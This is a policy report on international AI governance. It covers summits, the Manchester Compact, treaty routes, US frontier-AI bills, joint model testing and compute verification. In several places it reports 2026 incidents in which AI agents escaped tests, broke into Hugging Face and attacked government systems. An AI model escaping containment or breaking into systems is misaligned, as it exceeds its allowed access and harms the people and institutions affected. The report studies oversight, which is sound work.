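The presidents became involved later. The Irrawaddy reported that Obama wrote to Xi in March 2014 and raised the idea again when they met that month, but that Xi was noncommittal. In July, Chinese officials told the Americans that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in September. Goodell reports in *How a deal was sealed* that China's vice-premier then told Obama in New York that Xi had decided to go ahead and wanted to announce the deal in Beijing that autumn. This is unusually direct evidence that one leader changed the date of a deal. The date mattered because the Americans wanted other countries to see the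 targets well before Paris.

National interest explains much of what the United States and China committed to. Air pollution was angering Chinese city dwellers, and burning less coal would also reduce that pollution. Obama's officials had already proposed limits on emissions from power plants. But each country had long used the other's inaction as an excuse, according to C2ES's *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* (2016). When each side will act only if the other does, their leaders can remove that excuse by publicly committing together.

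It is harder to judge how much this contributed to the Paris Agreement. In a 2018 study, Parker and Karlsson used surveys from eight UN climate summits and concluded that American leadership was crucial, though the EU and China also competed to lead. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* points out that the agreement closely resembles the accord that many countries had rejected in Copenhagen. Obama attended both summits, so his leadership alone can't explain why the second succeeded. By 2015, China had a new leader, France was running the talks, and clean energy was cheaper.

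The announcement also depended on who held office. Goodell quotes a political scientist who wondered in 2014 whether the deal belonged to the United States or only to Obama. The later American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement suggest that it belonged only to Obama.

### Rishi Sunak's summit and the institute it left behind

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that countries should work together to understand the risks. The declaration gave governments no specific duties.

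Governments would have discussed AI that year without Sunak, since the G7 had started its Hiroshima process in May, before he announced the summit. But China is not in the G7. Sunak invited China to the summit despite objections from members of his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss, and a different host might well have left it out.

Sunak also created an AI Safety Institute, with its own technical staff, to test frontier models. He lost an election eight months later, but the new Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute has probably mattered more than the Declaration. It has tested leading models, and in November 2026 it wrote the letter on growing risks that another prime minister, Andy Burnham, used to justify his own plan. An institute is also harder for a successor to abandon than a declaration, because closing it means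 dismissing experts whose advice the government has come to use.

### Norway, Finland and Barbados

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control in September 2026. Like Aiken in 1958, they had a clear request and a respectable number of supporters, but not the United States. They had less support than Aiken from the main US rival, since the Soviet bloc voted for his paragraph while China stayed out of the Call. Seven weeks later, Norway and Finland joined the Paris Declaration, which dropped the demand for mandatory testing. Aiken's first attempt also shrank, to one paragraph, and he got most of the rest by returning to it for three years. It is too early to know whether Støre and Stubb will do the same.

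Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety with the United Nations in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and AI safety institutes attended. Mottley argued that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people, Xinhua reported. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities give poorer countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, probably the Nordic leaders' call.

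At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight. He suggested they could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete.

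A year would be very fast, even compared with the Montreal Protocol. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, and states had not yet chosen a successor when he spoke. He said he would advise his successor to take up the issue, but a secretary-general cannot make governments negotiate.

Mottley's influence is easier to see in the proposal for shared computing power than in Guterres's deadline, which he could have set in New York. A host with its own AI companies would have had less reason to put that proposal first. Shared computing power may help small countries test the models they use, but Barbados has neither the chips nor the money to provide it.

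### Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. In September he offered to broker a worldwide agreement on AI, calling Britain an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

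1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third could become rules that outsiders can check. The first is partly a research problem, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for the most capable models, and the fourth is too broad to enforce. None sets a capability threshold or a deadline. A British cybersecurity bill, by contrast, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

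The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Leaders would then have until the Manchester summit of November 2027, about when Guterres's deadline runs out, to agree on the Compact. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the timetable will hold.

Burnham will have the advantages that Tallberg describes. Britain will set the agenda, hold the private meetings and write the drafts, and the institute gives it technical knowledge that most G20 members lack. But the G20 works by consensus. South Africa, as chair, still got a declaration adopted at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States boycotted. Burnham could try the same in Manchester, but an AI compact without the United States would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based.

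Britain also has no law of its own on frontier AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, but a lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept rules that the chair has not written into its own law.

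### Trump and Xi as sponsors and obstacles

Donald Trump has mostly moved the United States away from common AI rules and towards direct deals. In September 2026 he dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax" that could let China catch up, according to Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026). The same month he hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. His government voted against the UN's scientific panel and did not join the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration.

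Yet Trump has agreed with Xi on regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents, which no other leader could have given China. Other governments can read this, and his talk of "minimum guardrails" in November, as an opening or as a way to avoid anything binding. His actions so far fit the second reading better.

The United States offers a rare comparison of two leaders of the same country. Three weeks after Trump took office, his government refused to sign the Paris summit statement, although it was milder than the code Joe Biden had backed. American companies and the rivalry with China had hardly changed between the two decisions, so the change of president is the best explanation for the reversal. Some of the effect may be due to Trump's party and advisers rather than to Trump himself.

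His power to block also depends on the rules. The General Assembly could appoint the UN panel's members by outvoting the United States, and his absence did not stop American companies from signing the Paris Declaration themselves.

Xi's influence is harder to isolate, because he has led China since 2012 and has no recent predecessor to compare him with. He announced a Chinese initiative on AI governance in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China has for decades wanted to speak for developing countries, so another Chinese leader might have sponsored something similar. Either way, a country that wants access to AI now has an alternative to Western-led talks and need not accept testing rules to get that access.

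### Would it have happened anyway?

A sceptic could argue that incidents and national interests set the agenda, and that leaders only decide when to act. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the number of leaders raising concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026. No single politician persuaded them all to do so. The Call for Control, the Paris Declaration, the Barbados summit and the Manchester Compact all followed within five months of reports that AI agents had escaped from tests or broken into real computers.

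The order of events only partly supports this view. Trump and Xi agreed to new AI talks in May 2026, before the Medicare breach. Burnham gave his Compact its name following a cyberattack on Britain's benefits department, which he said was probably carried out with AI tools, but he had announced his G20 plan two months earlier. The attack did not prompt the plan, though it may have made it more urgent.

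Leaders have also responded differently to reports of similar incidents. Breese describes reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Australia signed the Call for Control, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, urged Washington and Beijing to cooperate. Trump chose a voluntary code. National interest probably explains part of the difference, since the United States has developers to protect and Australia mainly has users. But it does not explain why Biden and Trump made different choices for the same country.

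The size of a leader's country affects what kind of result is possible.

| Leader | Main result | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| **Aiken** (small) | A formula that the NPT later used | Kennedy, then seven years of superpower talks |
| **Mottley** (small) | A proposal for shared computing power | Money and chips from others |
| **Sunak** (middle) | A declaration that China signed, and a testing institute | Developers' willingness to share their models |
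| **Obama and Xi** (great) | Paired targets before Paris | Successors who kept to them |
| **Trump and Xi** (great) | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Continued good relations |

Great powers can change what their own companies do, so an agreement between their leaders can have an effect within months, but it can also collapse after an election or a quarrel. Britain could build something useful alone because it had money and researchers, but it still needs companies to let it test their models. Leaders of small countries can mostly just propose texts and host meetings, and their proposals are more useful when they are ready early. Aiken could not persuade the US government to change its position, but by the time a new president changed it, other governments had already spent three years discussing an Irish text.

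## What legislators can do across borders

National leaders can propose AI rules on their own, but a legislature usually has to pass the laws that bind companies. Legislatures can also make an international agreement harder for the next leader to abandon, and they can write domestic laws compatible with those of other countries before any treaty exists.

### Refusing a treaty and setting conditions

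A legislature that has to approve a treaty can sometimes get better terms by refusing it. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected, by 378 votes to 196, an agreement that gave American counter-terrorism investigators data on European bank transfers. That July it approved a renegotiated version, which required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request before any data left Europe. But Europol's data protection supervisors soon complained that the requests were too vague to check properly.

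The European Parliament's refusal worked because the United States needed the data and the bank-transfer network had moved it to servers in Europe. But when American senators set terms for the Kyoto Protocol in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, other countries went ahead without the United States. Few legislatures other than the US Senate could hold up an AI agreement the way the European Parliament held up the bank-data agreement.

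Legislators can also state their conditions before talks begin and offer something in return. Under a procedure called trade promotion authority, the US Congress lists its aims for trade agreements. The president must notify Congress 90 days before starting talks and again 90 days before signing. If negotiators follow the procedure, Congress votes yes or no on the agreement without amending it. This reassures foreign governments that Congress won't reopen the bargain, an assurance that the Byrd-Hagel resolution didn't give. The last version expired in 2021, but Congress could write one for AI, with aims such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a right to inspect data centres.

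### Which agreements outlast a government

The United States has three main routes to a binding agreement. Britain and the EU each have their own.

| Route | Who approves | Example | How a later government can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Senate treaty** | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | New START, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010 | Presidents have withdrawn from treaties alone |
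| **US congressional-executive agreement** | The president and a majority in both houses | The 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico | A president may be able to withdraw alone, but the laws that carry it out remain until Congress repeals them |
| **US executive agreement** | The president alone | American entry into the Paris climate agreement | The next president can withdraw |
| **UK treaty** | Ministers, unless the House of Commons objects | Most British treaties | Ministers can usually withdraw, but changing domestic law takes an Act of Parliament |
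| **EU agreement** | The member governments and, for most important agreements, the European Parliament | The 2010 agreement on bank data | The EU institutions must decide to leave |

Treaties that need Senate approval are the hardest international agreements for the United States to make, but a president can sometimes leave one without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO with a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI treaty could come with a similar clause, though a president might still challenge it as unconstitutional.

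Treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements. Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, found this in a 2019 study of American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. But presidents may send the Senate the agreements they most want to last, so Senate approval may explain only part of the difference.

A congressional-executive agreement may suit AI better than a treaty because it can pass with fewer votes. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and trade promotion authority lowers that to a simple majority. The bill that approves the agreement can also put its duties into domestic law. Companies would still have to obey that law if a president withdrew from the agreement, unless Congress had written the law to end with it.

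In Britain, ministers must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. The House of Commons can block ratification by objecting repeatedly, but ministers can override an objection from the House of Lords by explaining their reasons. Neither house has to hold a vote, so a government with a majority can ratify quickly. However, a treaty that required British developers to report incidents would also need domestic law, which a later majority could repeal.

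EU agreements are slower to make but better protected against elections, because a new government in one member state cannot withdraw the whole EU from an agreement. They are harder to conclude when they cover matters that member states still control, because every national parliament may then have to approve them. An AI agreement with rules on national security would probably cover such matters.

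The channel between the US and China for AI incidents doesn't appear to have gone through any of these routes, so either government could close it without a vote. Congress may at least be able to read the terms, if they exist in writing. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress important non-binding international texts as well as binding ones, with some exceptions. The chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can request a particular text.

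### Writing domestic laws that fit together

Legislators can let a regulator rely on foreign tests. In 2012 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration to accept drug factory inspections by foreign authorities it judged capable. The agency assessed European inspectorates one by one and had approved those of all 28 EU members by July 2019. This took years even though drug inspection was a mature field, so recognition of AI tests may have to start with one or two institutes and a few types of test.

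Some AI laws already have clauses of this kind, but with gaps. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies certify high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet EU requirements or an equivalent standard. The article does not cover the duties for frontier models. California's SB 53 allows the state to accept incident reports made under federal rules that are equivalent to its own or stricter, but it has no such clause for foreign reports.

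California's Department of Technology must also advise legislators, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. The yearly review means other governments could also influence California, which could adopt a threshold they had agreed on.

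Legislators can also make the rights a law gives foreigners depend on what their home countries do. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave American companies rights against rivals who copied the layout of their chips. Foreign companies got the same rights only if their own countries protected American designs in a similar way or were making progress towards it. Japan passed a chip protection law in 1985, and in 1986 the European Community told its members to do the same. Countries also negotiated a treaty in 1989, but it never took effect. The timing suggests that the American condition contributed to Japan's decision, though Japan probably also wanted to protect its own chip industry.

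The 1984 law withheld a benefit from outsiders. A conditional law on AI could instead postpone a burden until rivals accept it too. Take the earlier race between two states, in which mutual restraint gives each 3 and racing gives each 1. Suppose each legislature can pass a law that limits its own developers only while the other country has the same limit in force:

| | B passes the conditional law | B does not |
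|---|---|---|
| **A passes the conditional law** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A does not** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Passing the law can never leave a state worse off, because the state does not have to restrain itself unless the other side does too. This removes the usual objection to going first. But the result depends on each side knowing whether the other is enforcing its limit, and it is much easier to see that a law has passed than to see what happens inside a data centre. A government that would rather win the AI race than have both sides restrained still has no reason to pass such a law.

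Market access gives legislators a more forceful tool. A US law from 1989 bans imports of shrimp from countries that do not protect sea turtles from fishing nets about as well as the United States does. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged it at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its judges accepted the law's purpose but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had given Caribbean and other nearby countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only four months, and it had negotiated seriously with only some countries. It then revised its rules to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 it won against a second complaint from Malaysia.

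A country that bars untested AI models would have a stronger legal case if it gave everyone the same deadline and accepted equivalent foreign safeguards. The shrimp ruling is only a partial guide, since many AI products are services and fall under different trade rules. Legislators can also protect companies from foreign rules, as the US Congress did with its law against the EU's aviation charges.

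### Britain in November 2026

Committees can question ministers and companies long before there is a bill to vote on. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she gave him two weeks to reply and warned that she would publish the answer. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI law and argued that developers pass too much liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

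On 13 October another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, began a long-term inquiry. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on the same day (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee therefore heard both sides of a dispute inside foreign companies, which few parliaments have managed.

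Its first report followed on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations on each. Britain has:

- no agreed definition of acceptable harm or risk
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on training, internal use and containment
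- no requirement to provide evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory incident reporting
- no power to restrict or halt a model's use
- too few safeguards for models that developers cannot recall once released
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee points out that companies' voluntary cooperation with Britain's AI Security Institute does not guarantee access before release or determine what happens when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A law would help with both, but only partly, because most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. The committee therefore wants an international convention on AI safety alongside domestic law. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

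Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out the principles behind his Manchester Compact and suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. Byrne said the principles echoed the committee's report, then asked whether companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene.

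At the hearing, the committee got the prime minister to explain his policy in public, but it is hard to tell how much the committee had changed that policy. Two of the principles, on incident reporting and independent verification, match gaps identified in its report. But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and his talks with companies and other leaders, and his G20 plan predated the inquiry.

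Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles first and that the government has no timetable for an AI bill. He did not accept the human rights committee's view that domestic law should go ahead at the same time, but he acknowledged that some safeguards might have to begin before the Manchester summit. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The government had emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November.

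There is a reasonable case for this order, since a British law written now might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees, and a small market has limited influence over foreign developers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. But waiting for those two could leave Britain for years without a legal right to test a model or learn of an incident. Parliament could avoid much of the conflict by passing the basic powers now and letting ministers set thresholds and reporting formats later, to match an international agreement. Burnham could then promise other governments that Britain would carry out the Compact quickly.

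### Three proposals in the US Congress

American legislators could do much more than British ones to change how companies build frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
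|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| **Stage** | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| **Who checks models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
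| **Main requirement** | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Tests before internal or outside use, and government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft published in June, which included a title on research, development and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July kept only the core on frontier oversight, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July version was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, and none of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. Foreign regulators may therefore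 still have to deal with California as well as Washington.

Schiff's bill would require a licence for each advanced model. In September, he had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that the law should require monitors at every company rather than rely on companies to volunteer.

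The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

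These limits would give an American president a legal way to carry out an agreement with China. At present, a president who promised to slow AI development would probably need Congress to pass a new law before companies had to comply. The liability rule might also let Australia claim damages for an intrusion like the Medicare breach, if foreign governments count as third parties.

The summaries of the three proposals describe domestic powers and mention no duty to warn foreign governments, no recognition of allies' tests and no clause that depends on a treaty. A licensing requirement for models released in the United States would presumably also apply to a Chinese company selling there, but it would have less effect on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

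Such clauses would be easiest to add now. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer says he is still seeking advice on the text. The outline appeared on 19 November, a day after the British committee's report, and covers at least seven of the ten gaps the committee identified, including access, incident reporting and the power to stop a model. If drafters in both countries defined an incident the same way, a developer could send one report to both governments.

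None of the proposals is likely to become law in its present form soon. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In the meantime, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This is much faster than legislation, but a later president could easily drop the requirement.

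### When parliaments act together

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which has about 180 national parliaments as members, adopted a resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law in October 2024. The resolution encourages parliaments to pass AI laws and scrutinise what governments do, but it is not binding. In December, the IPU published guidelines on how parliaments should use AI in their own work, which are useful for clerks but have little to do with frontier developers. It also tracks what parliaments are doing on AI policy and helped organise a conference on the subject in Malaysia in November 2025. China's legislature belongs to the IPU, but the US Congress has not taken part since the 1990s.

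The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly came closer to influencing a treaty. In October 2020 it called for a binding agreement on AI, and the Council's convention opened for signature four years later. But governments had set up a committee in 2019 to study the idea, so the assembly was supporting a process already under way.

Parliaments can also hold joint hearings. In November 2018, legislators from nine countries, including Argentina, Canada, Ireland and Singapore, met in London to question Facebook about disinformation and privacy, and signed a joint declaration on principles for internet law. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused to attend and sent a vice president, so the legislators left an empty chair for him. A parliament generally cannot force someone in another country to appear, and holding a joint hearing does not give it that power. But legislators can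 compare a company's answers and make it embarrassing for the company to tell each country something different. Australian, British and European legislators could usefully question OpenAI together, since each group has been trying separately to learn about its incidents.

### Public support for international rules

In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 76% of respondents wanted international laws to govern AI. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked who should regulate AI, so support for international laws does not mean that people want them instead of national ones.

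People disagree more about whom to trust. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked roughly 30,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Each figure below is the median across those countries.

| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | Median share of adults |
|---|---|
| Own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
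| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

An agreement run mainly by the United States and China would therefore start with little public trust elsewhere, which gives other countries another reason to want to help check it. Trust in one's own government also varies widely. In the United States, 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and neither tested whether people would accept drawbacks. Someone can favour international laws and still oppose a limit that slows a useful product or lets a rival country catch up. Hashim and colleagues mention a newer American poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Legislators considering a treaty would learn more from asking whether voters would still want a slowdown if China refused to join, and whether voters would allow foreign inspectors into American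 data centres to get China to agree.

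## Trials of joint testing and verification

Foreign inspectors could help enforce an AI agreement only if both sides trusted the inspectors' tests and the inspectors could check what a data centre's chips had computed. Friendly governments have tested AI models together since 2024. Methods for checking a rival's chips are much less developed, and no rival states are known to have tried them on each other.

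### The network of national testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links government bodies that test AI. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, members changed the name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, present it as part of a trend.

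Signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 recognised that the network can help make test methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions, according to the text on Government.nl. They did not give it the power to demand access to a model. Britain, Canada, France and Japan were the only network members to sign.

The network finished its first guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what a model is able to do. It leaves out tests of AI agents, of safeguards against misuse and of how a model tends to behave, which are the ones most relevant to the agents that escaped or attacked real computers in 2026. Members plan to give agents particular attention in later guides, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice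 and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

### What happened when institutes tested the same models

The network has published three joint exercises, and two of its members have since done one of their own.

| Exercise | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the tests | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
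| **February 2025** | Nine members | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| **July 2025** | Nine members | Four unnamed models | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |
| **Published in 2026** | Singapore and South Korea | Three unnamed models | 12 office, customer service and personal tasks |

Small differences in method changed the scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on the maths problems, Singapore first gave the model 89.9%, while Britain gave it 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three teams compared their code and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final answer. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

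On the reading test, the model scored 73.3% in Britain's run, 77.5% in Singapore's and 82.7% in the United States'. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. Regulators need one test to learn how a model performs for ordinary users and another to learn the most it can do. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators always to grade answers in the same way, but lets them vary the instructions to suit the purpose of the test.

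Grading was the main difficulty in the exercise on harmful requests. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. An AI model also graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. These disagreements arose most often when the tested model gave a warning but still supplied the harmful information, and the AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

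The July 2025 exercise switched from testing chatbots to testing agents. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent failed if it carried out any part of a harmful task or refused a harmless one. Agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One AI grader disagreed with humans about 23% of the time, and the other about 28%.

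In the hacking tests, changing the setting that controls the randomness of a model's output lowered one model's score but hardly affected the other's. Faults in the test computers also turned up in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. A government that saw only the final score might conclude that a model was bad at hacking when the test was partly broken.

Singapore and South Korea then tried a stricter comparison, reported in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The two institutes agreed on the tasks, models and grading criteria but built their test systems separately. On the tasks Singapore designed, one model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of South Korea's. Under a legal threshold of 50%, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea.

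The safety results alone were more consistent. For every model and both sets of tasks, the two institutes' figures for fully safe runs differed by less than 8 percentage points. Most of the 23-point gap came from whether the agent finished its task correctly, which depended more on the tools each institute had built. Mutual recognition may therefore be possible sooner for some kinds of result than for others, but countries would need to repeat one another's tests to find out which.

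*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces who did what in the network's three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and there is no record of Canada or Kenya running any. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tests. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead.

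All these institutes wanted to agree, and they shared their methods to find out why they had disagreed. The exercises are good evidence that allies can reduce differences in testing, but they don't show whether inspectors could catch a state that was hiding something.

### How many chips a large training run needs

Inspectors would mostly look for chips, and a simple formula gives the number a training run needs:

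chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

The table is based on the assumption that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts of power, including cooling. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days.

| Size of run | Chips, if it takes 90 days | Power | Chips, if it takes a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
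| **10^25 operations (EU threshold)** | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| **10^26 (California's threshold)** | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| **10^27** | 320,000 | 450 MW | 79,000 | 110 MW |

Chips that are twice as fast would halve the number needed. Even so, a 90-day run of 10^27 operations would be very hard to hide, because it needs as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces. A run at the EU's threshold could fit inside an ordinary commercial building, especially if it were spread over a year. An agreement that covered only the largest runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one that used the EU's threshold.

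Counting chips also leaves a margin of error, as weighing plutonium does. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 96% of them, 40,000 are missing. Those chips may have broken or gone to buyers who kept poor records, but together they could also complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

### Checking an agreement step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared work is what the state claims, and that the state has no large undeclared projects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 methods, some of which need the suspected state's permission. Together, the two studies suggest a process with five steps.

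| Step | Works now | Prototype or early research | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declare data centres and large runs** | Companies notify the EU about their largest models | None between rivals | A register that rival states share |
| **Compare with chip sales and power use** | Sales records, satellite images and electricity data | Estimates of what chips are doing from their power use | Meters that both sides trust |
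| **Inspect sites** | Visiting a building and counting chips | Chips that keep secure records of their use | A right to visit data centres and chip factories at short notice |
| **Confirm what a run computed** | Security features that check a chip's own software | Repeating samples of a training run | Devices that record the data passing between chips |
| **Protect whistleblowers** | National laws that cover some employees | None across borders | A safe way to report to foreign inspectors |

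In a **declaration**, each state would list its large data centres and give the dates, number of chips and total computing for each large run. Europe already requires part of this, as a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the 10^25 threshold. But those reports go from companies to a regulator, whereas a declaration would require two rival governments to tell each other where some of their most valuable buildings are.

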